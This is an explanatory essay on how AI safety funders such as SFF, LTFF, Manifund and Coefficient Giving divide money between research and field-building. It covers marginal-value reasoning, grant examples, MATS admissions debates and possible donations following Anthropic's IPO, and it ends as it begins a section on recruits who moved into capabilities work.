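# Funding AI safety field-building versus funding research

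## What funders are choosing between, and how they have split the money

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. AI companies, universities and governments pay for part of this work. A small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest, and they have to divide their money between research and field-building. Research, also called object-level research, is work on the safety problem itself, such as experiments on AI models, mathematical theory or policy analysis. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, increases the number, skill or coordination of people in AI safety. It includes courses, fellowships, shared offices, events and incubators for new organisations.

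Two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which for years made small grants to individuals and young projects, show the difference between funding research and funding field-building. Both were for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In October 2023 the fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 for research with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. In December it gave Brian Tan $61,460 to pilot a programme in Manila to train interpretability researchers.

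Many grants fund both research and field-building. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a supervised project, and LTFF paid a number of its fellows to finish or extend their projects. One of them, Hoagy Cunningham, received $35,923 to draft a paper on the same line of work as Smith's. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe the paper as some of the more exciting interpretability work of its year. They also believe that the AI company Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. The money therefore paid for research and also helped people move from a training programme into jobs, which is the purpose of field-building. Similarly, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received early money through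 Manifund, a platform for small grants. By 2025 Manifund had given him a budget to make his own grants. Any split between the two categories therefore depends partly on how the person counting classifies such grants.

### The rule for dividing a budget

A funder with a fixed budget does the most good by dividing it so that the next dollar would do equal good in research or field-building. If the next dollar would do more good in one, the funder should move money there from the other. The split should therefore depend on marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, which can differ greatly from the good done by the average dollar.

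Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder has $8 million to split between research and field-building. The first dollar of research does 10 units of good, and this falls by 1 unit with each million spent because the funder pays for the best projects first. Field-building starts at 6 units and falls at the same rate. After R million for research and F million for field-building, the next dollar does 10 − R units of good in research and 6 − F in field-building. The best split makes these equal, with $6 million for research and $2 million for field-building, so the next dollar does 4 units of good in either. Research still does more good per dollar on average (7 units against 5). But if the funder put all $8 million into research for that reason, its last dollar would do 2 units of good, while the first dollar of field-building would have done 6.

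Now suppose that research groups run short of people they can hire. Extra money mostly bids up the pay of the same few researchers, so each million lowers the value of the next research dollar by 2 units instead of 1. The condition becomes 10 − 2R = 6 − F, and the best split moves to $4 million each. A funder who kept the old split would waste its sixth million in research, because the value of another research dollar reaches zero at $5 million. People are now the bottleneck, the input whose increase would add most to the field's output. The best research is as valuable as before, but the value of additional research dollars falls faster.

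Successful field-building raises the value of research money a year or two later, because newly trained researchers need salaries. The example leaves this out by treating the two uses as independent. LTFF saw the effect after it gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, when junior researchers had few ways to try research under supervision. Its managers considered it a drawback that MATS led to fewer managed positions than an internship inside an organisation. Many fellows came back to LTFF for stipends to continue on their own.

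A funder can also save the money to spend later, which is a third option alongside field-building and research. The appeal of waiting depends on what the money will be worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that several of the largest safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI, and asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One reply was that such a loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

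### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is far bigger than the other funders discussed here. It spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025, and its capacity-building team gave over $150 million. These figures differ in scope, so dividing the second by the first doesn't give the share spent on field-building. The capacity-building team also supports people working on catastrophic risks other than AI, and some grants in the AI safety total would count as field-building whichever team made them.

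Single research grants from Coefficient Giving can exceed a smaller funder's yearly budget. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. Smaller funders mostly decide how to fill the funding gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves, so a small grant from one of them to a well-known training programme may only mean that the programme already has money.

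### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It comes closer than any other funder to applying the equal-value rule literally. In its S-process, evaluators write down marginal values, which an algorithm turns into grants.

1. Organisations apply. Trusted advisers called speculators approve small early grants for the applications they like, and an applicant needs one of these to be sure of a full evaluation.
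2. Tallinn chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve: six on a main track, three on a track about fairness and three on a track about freedom.
3. For each application, a recommender draws a curve for the value of money to that organisation. The curve has three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar does no further good, and how sharply the line bends in between.
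4. Recommenders compare notes, discuss the cases where they disagree most and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws curves of the same sort for the recommenders, which express how much he values letting each of them direct a first dollar, a later dollar and so on.
6. The algorithm then allocates the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender who stands highest on Tallinn's curves, and from there to the organisation that stands highest on that recommender's curves. The values drop accordingly and the next $1,000 follows, until the budget runs out.
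7. Tallinn makes his final adjustments.

The recommenders do not vote, so an organisation gets money if one of them rates it highly, even if the others are indifferent. The curves also favour applicants who can credibly say they could use a lot of money, since the curve for an organisation that could use only $100,000 drops to zero very quickly. This may favour a programme that can always add another cohort over a lone theorist, though the 2025 results suggest no strong effect of that kind.

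The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, compared with an initial estimate of $10–20 million. About $29 million was for AI work and roughly $2.6 million for biosecurity, the second-largest area. The announcement names each recipient and amount but does not separate field-building from research, so the table below sorts the larger AI grants by the recipient's main activity. It counts an organisation as field-building if it mainly trains, hosts or connects people who work on AI safety, and as research if it mainly produces findings or analysis. The table leaves out groups with large programmes of both kinds, such as FAR AI ($919,000), the Centre for the Governance of AI ($756,000) and the ILINA Program ($369,000). It also leaves out advocacy and public communication, including the Machine Intelligence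 Research Institute ($1,607,000), which was once a theory group and now works mostly on persuading the public and policymakers.

| Recipient | Main activity | Total recommended | Part that depends on matching donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Field-building** | | | |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the LessWrong forum and a conference venue | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| PIBBSS | Fellowships for researchers from other sciences | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
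| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Local community and training | $336,000 | $36,000 |
| MATS | Mentored research fellowship | $289,000 | none |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time team projects for newcomers | $200,000 | $110,000 |
| **Research** | | | |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios of AI development | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
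| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Policy research | $719,000 | $239,000 |
| ACS Research | Research on complex systems and alignment | $706,000 | $306,000 |

The five research grants total about $5.6 million, about 1.8 times the $3.2 million or so for the five field-building grants. The ratio rises to about 2.4 if one counts only money that does not depend on the recipient raising matching donations ($3.6 million against $1.5 million). PIBBSS accounts for much of the rise, since all but $20,000 of its $1 million was a pledge to match outside gifts. The sorting rule excludes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000), which trains reporters. Counting journalists as part of the field would raise the field-building total to $3.9 million. SFF's largest AI grants appear to have leaned towards research in 2025,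 by a margin that depends on a few debatable classifications.

Main-track recommenders supplied $1,245,000 of Lightcone's money and only $12,000 of PIBBSS's, while Freedom-track recommenders supplied $26,000 of Lightcone's and $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's. A different panel could easily have produced a different balance, so these totals are poor evidence that the recommenders shared a considered view of what field-building is worth.

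The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what the recommenders would have funded next with money beyond Tallinn's. This is arguably more useful to an outside donor than the main list, because it shows where the recommenders would direct additional money. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds and to announce the main recommendations in September. Three of those rounds concern climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so not all of that money is for AI safety.

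### The Long-Term Future Fund

SFF funds individuals only if an established charity agrees to receive the money for them. LTFF filled that gap for most of its history. Applications to LTFF grew from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, while the money available to it shrank. At the end of 2022, its managers raised their funding bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, and they raised it several more times before September 2023.

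Zhang and colleagues report that in the eleven months to March 2024, the fund recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million across 141 of them, an average of about $38,000. It accepted 159 of the 672 applications it seriously considered, or 23.7%. The rate was 19.3% if the applications it rejected at first glance are included.

Managers' reasons for individual grants show how they weighed training against research. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted the research he proposed, but did not treat this as decisive because the grant was meant to build his skills. Instead, they compared him with the MATS graduates who barely met their standard for funding, and judged that he was better at setting his own direction but had less access to expert mentors. He later published several papers and was accepted to four of the six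 doctoral programmes he applied to.

Joshua Clymer asked for $1,500 to rent computing power for a paper on whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The managers liked the proposal because it was cheap, feasible and aimed at an obvious difficulty in alignment. The paper found that the models did not reliably carry the behaviour over. A funder can judge from the result whether a grant like this was worth the money, whereas the value of Mukobi's degree depends mostly on what he does over the next decade.

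A third grant, of $99,330, went to Alignment Ecosystem Development for websites that help newcomers find their way into the field. One manager strongly supported it, while two others who had looked closely thought it fell short and worried that a weak website might put able people off. The managers voted to approve it, consistent with the fund's habit of leaning towards yes when one manager is very keen and the rest are more neutral. SFF built the same preference for a single enthusiast into its algorithm, and it probably helps field-building projects whose benefits are diffuse and hard to document.

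Formal calculation played a small part in these decisions. One manager guessed that his colleagues explicitly estimated costs and benefits for 5–20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and applied rough rules within each class. A third described a rough form of the equal-value rule, which compared each application with an imagined grant that only just deserved funding. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether three of the borderline grants would do more good. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* let donors see the same comparison by describing lightly fictionalised projects that had narrowly passed or failed, since extra donations would pay for work of about that quality.

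The managers also raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability because other funding and jobs in the field had grown, partly as a result of work by LTFF's own grantees. They had much less evidence about training. In 2023 a donor asked what share of people with "upskilling" grants, which pay for a period of study, were doing useful work several years later. The fund had no public figures, but its managers had made some light internal checks, thought the grants often worked well, and hoped to publish a proper evaluation.

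LTFF closed in 2026. Its managers wanted to work on other projects, and some of the unusual grants they cared about most had become legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund. They also noted that other funders now made many small grants for technical work, career changes and field-building, which had not been true when LTFF began in 2017. Two successors share its remaining money. The Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, receives about a quarter and takes open applications for early-stage projects. The old managers direct up to three-quarters, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new pool that uses the S-process and accepts individuals and for-profit companies. The pool expected to disburse $15–25 million in its first round. Lightcone Infrastructure, the largest field-building recipient in the SFF table, organises the pool, so it now both receives field-building money and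 runs a process that divides money between field-building and research.

### Manifund

Manifund gives AI safety experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more to grant on their own judgement. It had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors for 2025. Most grants for early projects were to be between $5,000 and $50,000, and the money could arrive in under a week.

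Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and MATS mentor, had used part of an earlier budget for a grant to MATS itself. In its guidance to regrantors that year, Manifund described this as less exciting than his grants to the people he mentored there, "who have less funding and less visibility." Manifund was considering what would have happened without each grant. Coefficient Giving should already know about an organisation that has raised over $1 million, so a small grant to it may only replace money that would have come anyway, while a mentee with a half-finished project may have nobody else to ask. The preference would reverse for a training programme that large funders had overlooked.

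Manifund's regrantors have funded both research and field-building. Four of them gave a total of $143,200 to Timaeus, then a new group studying how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Apart Research, which also received support through Manifund, runs short research competitions and helps promising participants turn their entries into papers. Donors to Timaeus were backing a specific research agenda and the few people pursuing it, whereas Apart's donors were betting that a steady flow of newcomers would include some good researchers, without knowing which ones or what they would work on.

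Regrantors publish their reasons, and Manifund thinks that early comments on the Timaeus grant by Hubinger and by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended another $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $206,000 depended on it finding other donors.

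## The case for spending more on field-building

Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, set out the main argument for field-building in March 2026. A researcher with some spare time could do more research or bring an equally able friend into the field. The extra research would add a little to the researcher's lifetime contribution, while recruiting the friend would nearly double it by adding a second career. Bergal calls this multiplier argument naive as it stands. It depends on how good the forgone research would have been and how easy it is to recruit people of the same ability.

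She mostly relies on her own judgement about the value of the forgone research. In 2021 she divided her time between technical safety grants and field-building grants, and came to think that the field-building team was doing several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She later moved to that team full-time. She thinks the technical opportunities have improved significantly since then, but still considers field-building massively underrated. Her boldest claim is that many of the people next in line for a job at large research and policy organisations, such as Apollo, Redwood, the policy institute RAND or Anthropic's safety teams, could found a leading field-building organisation or help set its direction early on, and would do more good that way. She admits that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work, and that one could make a plausible case for various conclusions.

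Bergal writes mainly for people choosing careers, and her argument needs another step before it applies to money. Someone who recruits a friend doesn't have to pay the friend's salary, but a funder may have to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experienced researcher costs $200,000 a year, so $1 million buys five years of research. The same money could fund a 30-place fellowship. Suppose three fellows enter the field only because of it, each stays for four years, and a year of their work is worth half a year of the experienced researcher's. The fellowship then yields the equivalent of six years of research, at about $167,000 each. But employing the three for four years at $150,000 a year each costs another $1.8 million, which raises the cost per equivalent year to about $467,000. Field-building is the better use of money here only if someone else, such as an AI company or a government,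 pays the salaries, or if every good experienced researcher already has funding.

### Evidence that programmes change careers

Bergal argues that programmes can make a substantial difference to people's careers, however chaotic career choices may seem. Her main evidence comes from two surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team questioned a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In an open-ended question, the team asked for the four most important influences on their current path, so people could name a partner as easily as a programme.

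In 2023, 60% of the 329 survey respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Of all respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the EA Global conferences or their regional versions. These conferences are for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

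These answers make it hard to argue that programmes have no effect on careers. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because the team surveyed people who had stayed in the field or looked promising. If a university group had 100 members and one became a safety researcher, the survey could include that one person but would miss the other 99. The team was also asking about programmes it paid for, and some respondents may have hoped for grants from it.

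Naming a programme as an influence also doesn't show what would have happened without it. Bergal collected career stories from people whose work she rates highly, and Hobbhahn's shows the difficulty. Someone handed him a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to work on safety, began safety research in 2022 with an LTFF grant, joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo. The book, the grant and MATS could each get credit for his career, but he was already doing safety research before he joined MATS. Another person Bergal quotes says that a grant and a fellowship made them useful much faster, but that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. A programme that only speeds people up is worth far less than one that creates whole careers. If the three fellows in the invented example would have entered the field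 a year later without the fellowship, it yields the equivalent of one and a half years of research instead of six.

The survey results don't compare costs, so a funder can't use them to tell whether a dollar achieves more when spent on university groups than on conferences, let alone more than when spent on research. They also provide little evidence on several of the programmes that now receive much of the money. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was still new in 2023, and five named the online AI safety course that BlueDot Impact now runs. The 2023 survey is mostly evidence about the student groups, career advice and conferences that draw people in, and much less about the fellowships that train them for research.

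### Founders and the jobs they create

People who have decided to work on AI safety still need somewhere to do it. Hobbhahn argued in 2023, soon after starting Apollo, that the field needed more organisations because existing ones were turning away too many good people. He thought Apollo's own hiring round had attracted enough of them to staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure covered people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure added those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no solid method for these estimates.

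On this account, the field was short of absorption capacity, meaning the number of newcomers that existing organisations can hire and supervise well. Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 each to try out a research agenda for about a year. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work. Hobbhahn replied to the objection that mentors were the real shortage by arguing that many capable mentors held jobs at large AI companies where they did little mentoring, and that fairly junior people could learn to mentor if given the chance.

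Two years later, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) extended the argument from research organisations to field-building. Kidd reported that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by 50% a year and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of people working in safety research grew by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Kidd wants it to grow 10- to 100-fold in that time, which would require roughly 33% to 78% a year. He thinks too few people become founders because research jobs bring higher status, often better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, and because funders have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations.

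Kidd helps run MATS and declares the conflict of interest. He also describes his post as "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like." His growth figures fit the view that capable people are going unused, but applications could also be rising because weaker candidates have heard of the programme. And if a shortage of jobs limits the field, the figures support creating new employers more strongly than adding places on training programmes, whose graduates would compete for the same jobs.

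A small grant to founders can create an organisation that a large funder later supports. Apollo and Timaeus both received early money through Manifund. Manifund reports that Apollo has grown from eight people to around forty. Timaeus later merged with a group called Resolution and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Manifund calculates that if its early grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting. That figure is based on what a later funder was willing to pay rather than on what Timaeus's research has achieved, and Timaeus was singled out after the fact as the best result.

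One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that founders might matter more than employees because an organisation that loses a good candidate can usually hire someone nearly as good, but without its founder it might not exist. Another pointed out that this is true only if the organisation does something new. A fifth company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would mostly compete with the other four for staff and money.

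Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and MATS mentor, doubted that the field could get many more good founders just by encouraging people. He generally recommends founding an organisation only after some experience in AI safety, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor and often get no clear sign when those judgements are wrong. He considered field-building somewhat less risky than research in this respect, but struggled to think of any organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that Nanda had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first took him on, and had since become one of the field's most valuable mentors. This is a good example of learning on the job, but Nanda was joining a programme that other people ran. If Nanda is right about founders, most of them will have to come from research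 organisations, and the work they give up will be more valuable than a newcomer's, which would make the first condition of Bergal's argument harder to meet.

### Money from AI companies

The case for field-building is stronger if donations are about to grow faster than the supply of good people and projects. EA Funds, which hosted LTFF, launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, betting that this would happen and that the field lacked organisations able to use the money. In the earlier example, a funder split $8 million equally because research groups had run short of people to hire. If the budget rises to $11 million, the same rule adds $1 million to research and $2 million to field-building, for totals of $5 million and $6 million. Beyond $11 million, more money does no good in either until the supply of people has grown.

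Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its staff and founders might give away very large sums. About half of its employees take part in a programme for donating shares (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. One estimate put the pledged shares at about $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's regulatory filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

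Little of this money can be donated yet. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and most of the founders' shares may stay locked up for up to a year. Neither Canelakes nor Pollard reports any gift since the sale to AI safety research or field-building. They mostly describe preparation, much of it for other causes. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected more money for such work later. It is also looking for outside donors who can give over $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nobody knows what share of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety.

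Field-building takes time to produce results, which is a reason to start before the donations arrive. A funder who waits may find too few good people and projects to fund. But starting early risks training people for jobs that never appear. Something like this happened in 2022, when people left their jobs to start safety projects because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was paying for generous grants. FTX collapsed that November, and they had to compete for much less money. Anthropic is a very different company, but its share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. A funder can limit the risk by expanding programmes one cohort at a time, and by favouring training that would also help people get jobs at AI companies or in government.

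### Whether grantmakers are the shortage

A shortage of grantmakers may also limit how much additional money can be spent. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving made this claim in May 2026, while recruiting grantmakers. He expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

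His colleague Julian Hazell has offered some evidence. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Hazell thinks each dollar still did about as much good. If the team had been short of good projects instead of staff, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. But the grantmakers were judging their own grants, and much of the research they funded is too recent to assess.

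A commenter who has sometimes evaluated applications for SFF found the claim puzzling. He named five organisations, including Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and noted that SFF distributes millions with evaluators who work for only a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient Giving likes may still have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, because its next project falls below the standard for funding, or because no grantmaker has had time to consider it yet. More importantly, he expected new staff to spend much of their time identifying projects that nobody had proposed and finding people to lead them, which takes far more work per dollar than reviewing applications.

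The LTFF manager who announced that fund's closure disagreed that a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the largest obstacle to spending billions well. He thought the field more badly needed the ability to notice important considerations that others had missed, and to act on them. He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability, so LTFF relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or field-building. Manifund makes a related argument that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of a few good projects that the professional has never come across.

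Muehlhauser wants grantmakers who can see what is missing and find a founder for it, which takes the sort of judgement the LTFF manager describes. The two differ mainly over whether to hire such people full-time or have them make grants alongside other work. On either view, adding staff to sort applications would not be enough. Much of what Muehlhauser wants grantmakers to do is itself field-building.

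### What researchers think of the trade

Two prominent researchers at Redwood have supported Bergal's case for a shift towards field-building, even though researchers compete with it for grants. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, sees MATS and Redwood as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. Redwood mainly employs its own researchers, while MATS trains people who often go on to work elsewhere. Shlegeris finds it very unclear which approach has worked better, but considers MATS at least competitive and thinks that anyone who advised against working on it in its early days has turned out to be wrong. He was more cautious about Bergal's claim that many marginal hires could lead field-building organisations. He did not know how many had the ability, but said that those who did should strongly consider it. His support is not neutral, since Bergal chose whom to ask and her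 employer funds Redwood, but it carries some weight because he runs an organisation that takes the rival approach.

Ryan Greenblatt also thinks the field does too little field-building, but he wants researchers to do more of it alongside their research. He thinks each makes the other more valuable. Redwood's history gives some support to this. Max Nadeau planned to spend three days there helping to teach its machine learning course, but stayed for six weeks. He then became an intern at Redwood and later a technical safety grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Adam Kaufman did his MATS project at Redwood and has worked there since. In both cases, a research organisation supplied the teaching and experience that made the recruitment work. A funder who cuts grants to research groups to pay for more fellowships could therefore end up with more fellows and fewer people able to supervise them.

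## The case for putting research first

A fellowship can add places within months, but it can't add experienced supervisors that quickly. People learn to supervise research mostly by doing research for years. A funder who thinks supervisors are the bottleneck therefore has a reason to pay for research, even if their aim is to grow the field.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire and what stopped them from hiring more. John Teichman did all the interviews, with people from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical safety, so the governance findings come from a smaller sample.

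Technical organisations complained most about a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even with money to spare, they could take on few juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a handful before the mentoring gets worse. So they looked for people who needed almost no supervision, and relied heavily on whether they or a trusted colleague had already worked with the candidate. Some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them.

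These are one interviewer's impressions, and nobody counted answers. But self-interest is unlikely to explain the finding, because MATS's work is training newcomers and the finding implies that more trained newcomers won't help much on their own. *AI safety undervalues founders* also reported that applications were growing faster than the field, which is consistent with the finding. If applications to be a MATS fellow grow 1.8-fold a year and the number of researchers grows 1.25-fold, there will be three times as many applicants per researcher after three years.

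Research grants help with the shortage of supervisors if they turn mid-level researchers into senior ones. A grant that keeps a promising researcher in a good group for another three years may produce a supervisor, but a grant for computing power or for someone who never mentors will not. Kidd has also said that organisations struggle to grow even with extra money. So the shortage lowers the marginal value of research money too, at least when that money is meant for hiring.

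It may be better to change the training. Several people told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish fellows who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. They also asked for standardised assessments from mentors, practice in large shared codebases and, for governance, placements inside government. MATS already offers some longer training, and accepted 75% of the fellows in one recent programme for a six-month extension. It could also train managers. One commenter on MATS's admissions estimated that each manager enables five to ten more people to run experiments. On that estimate, ten new managers would create 50 to 100 jobs if there were funding for the salaries.

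Mentors may also be less scarce than they seem. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. Many people are willing to mentor, but too few are rated highly enough by MATS's selection committee. If the committee is too cautious, more mentors are available than the interviews suggest.

Employers currently want what MATS calls Iterators, who can quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. MATS thinks producing people who set agendas may already be worth more to the field than producing people who work on existing agendas.

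Critics had pressed MATS on this in 2024, after it published an earlier report on what safety teams were looking for. Funders had told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions. One critic inferred that a capable young person would struggle to get a year's salary, renewable for up to three years, to think about alignment from scratch. If so, few people would try because they saw no funding for it, and funders would then see few people worth backing. Another critic pointed out that employers' needs are a poor guide to what the field needs. If 10,000 people worked on interpretability and ten on the theory of agents, nearly all the jobs would be in interpretability, whichever mattered more.

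MATS's side replied that stipends with no questions asked might achieve little without mentors, useful feedback or access to leading AI models. It suggested a doctorate, which comes with a supervisor and several years of pay, and offered to consider funding such applicants. The first critic had looked through a list of professors interested in AI and existential safety, and guessed that only one or two of the dozen or so familiar ones would really support open-ended work. Academics have to publish, and a student who spends two years on an idea that fails has nothing to publish.

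A long stipend is a research grant to somebody without a track record. It gets around the shortage of supervisors only if the recipient can make progress without one, and neither side had much evidence on how many people can. After the 2025 interviews, MATS is closer to its critics on the value of new agendas, but there is still little evidence on how many people can work unsupervised. One MATS mentor, who spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, recently tried a compromise by choosing fellows who would be happy to do the same without feeling pressure to produce a paper. This costs no more than an ordinary fellowship place, so a funder could test the idea before paying for three-year stipends.

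### Whether recruits stay on the problem

A recruit adds little to the field by working on the wrong problem. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that people easily overestimate multiplier effects because recruits drift from the problem that matters to an easier one that doesn't. The commenter accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the hard parts of alignment. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. The commenter admitted to knowing none of the details and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but maintained that deferring to a committee did not excuse choosing the wrong research.

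Kidd had also said that the bar for getting into MATS had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who thought the quality of the typical fellow had obviously fallen over several cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

Kidd's first piece of evidence was the admission rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. This shows that MATS became much harder to get into, but not that its fellows became better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people, 100 of them strong, apply for 100 places, and the selectors mistake 2% of the weak applicants for strong ones. Only four weak applicants look strong, so almost everyone admitted is strong. If fame then attracts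 another 2,000 applicants, all of them weak, 44 weak applicants look strong. About 31 of the 100 places now go to weak applicants, although the admission rate has dropped to 4.3%. If the number of strong applicants had grown in proportion to the total, weak applicants would still have received only about 4% of the places.

Habryka expects a prestigious programme to draw people who learn to look like what the selectors want, and he thinks those who feel entitled to a place may weaken the field's judgement more widely. Kidd has felt little such pressure at MATS. Another commenter noted that banks and consultancies cope with many ambitious applicants, though they can tell fairly soon whether a new employee is any good, which AI safety organisations often can't do.

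Kidd also reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, had all improved. The coding scores are probably the easiest to compare across years, but they only measure coding. Ratings show whether fellows satisfied their mentors, but the mentors had changed. Habryka suspected that more of them now wanted machine-learning skill above all, and Kidd largely agreed but saw this as a good thing. Habryka suggested plotting ratings separately for each mentor, which would help because a mentor who has taught several cohorts is more likely to have applied the same standard throughout. Placements show that employers want MATS fellows, but not whether those employers are doing the right work.

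The critics rely on personal impressions, which can capture a fellow's sense of purpose, as the other measures do not, but come from small and uneven samples. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen compared the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, both of which he had attended, and guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The later cohort included some excellent people but fewer who greatly impressed him, though the earlier one also had more people who were very incompetent. He had met some fellows who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but he believed that most were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. His account partly supports Habryka's claim but makes "half" look too high.

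A commenter replying to Lermen suggested that both sides could be right. Early fellows had sought out an obscure field, while later ones had to pass stricter tests of coding skill. The average fellow could therefore have improved while the number of outstanding ones fell. If a few people account for most of a field's progress, the early cohorts might have done more good despite their weaker members. The commenter described this argument as about 80% armchair reasoning. If it is right, though, extra places and higher average scores would be poor signs of success for a funder to rely on.

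Others in that discussion disagreed about what the field is short of. One thought that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and so favoured selecting for technical skill. Another replied that the field has few ideas that are likely to solve alignment. Someone else recalled that a third to a half of the projects in the fifth MATS cohort were in mechanistic interpretability, and thought the field would be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers there. MATS later moved away from that area. Research funders can also crowd into one area, but a training programme repeats the mistake with each cohort and passes it on to people who are only starting to form their own views.

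### Recruits who work on capabilities

Some recruits end up making AI more powerful. Between 2018 and 2020, Adam Scholl helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at its AIRCS workshops, partly because he was excited about multiplier effects. His most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later this person quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it when Scholl told the story.

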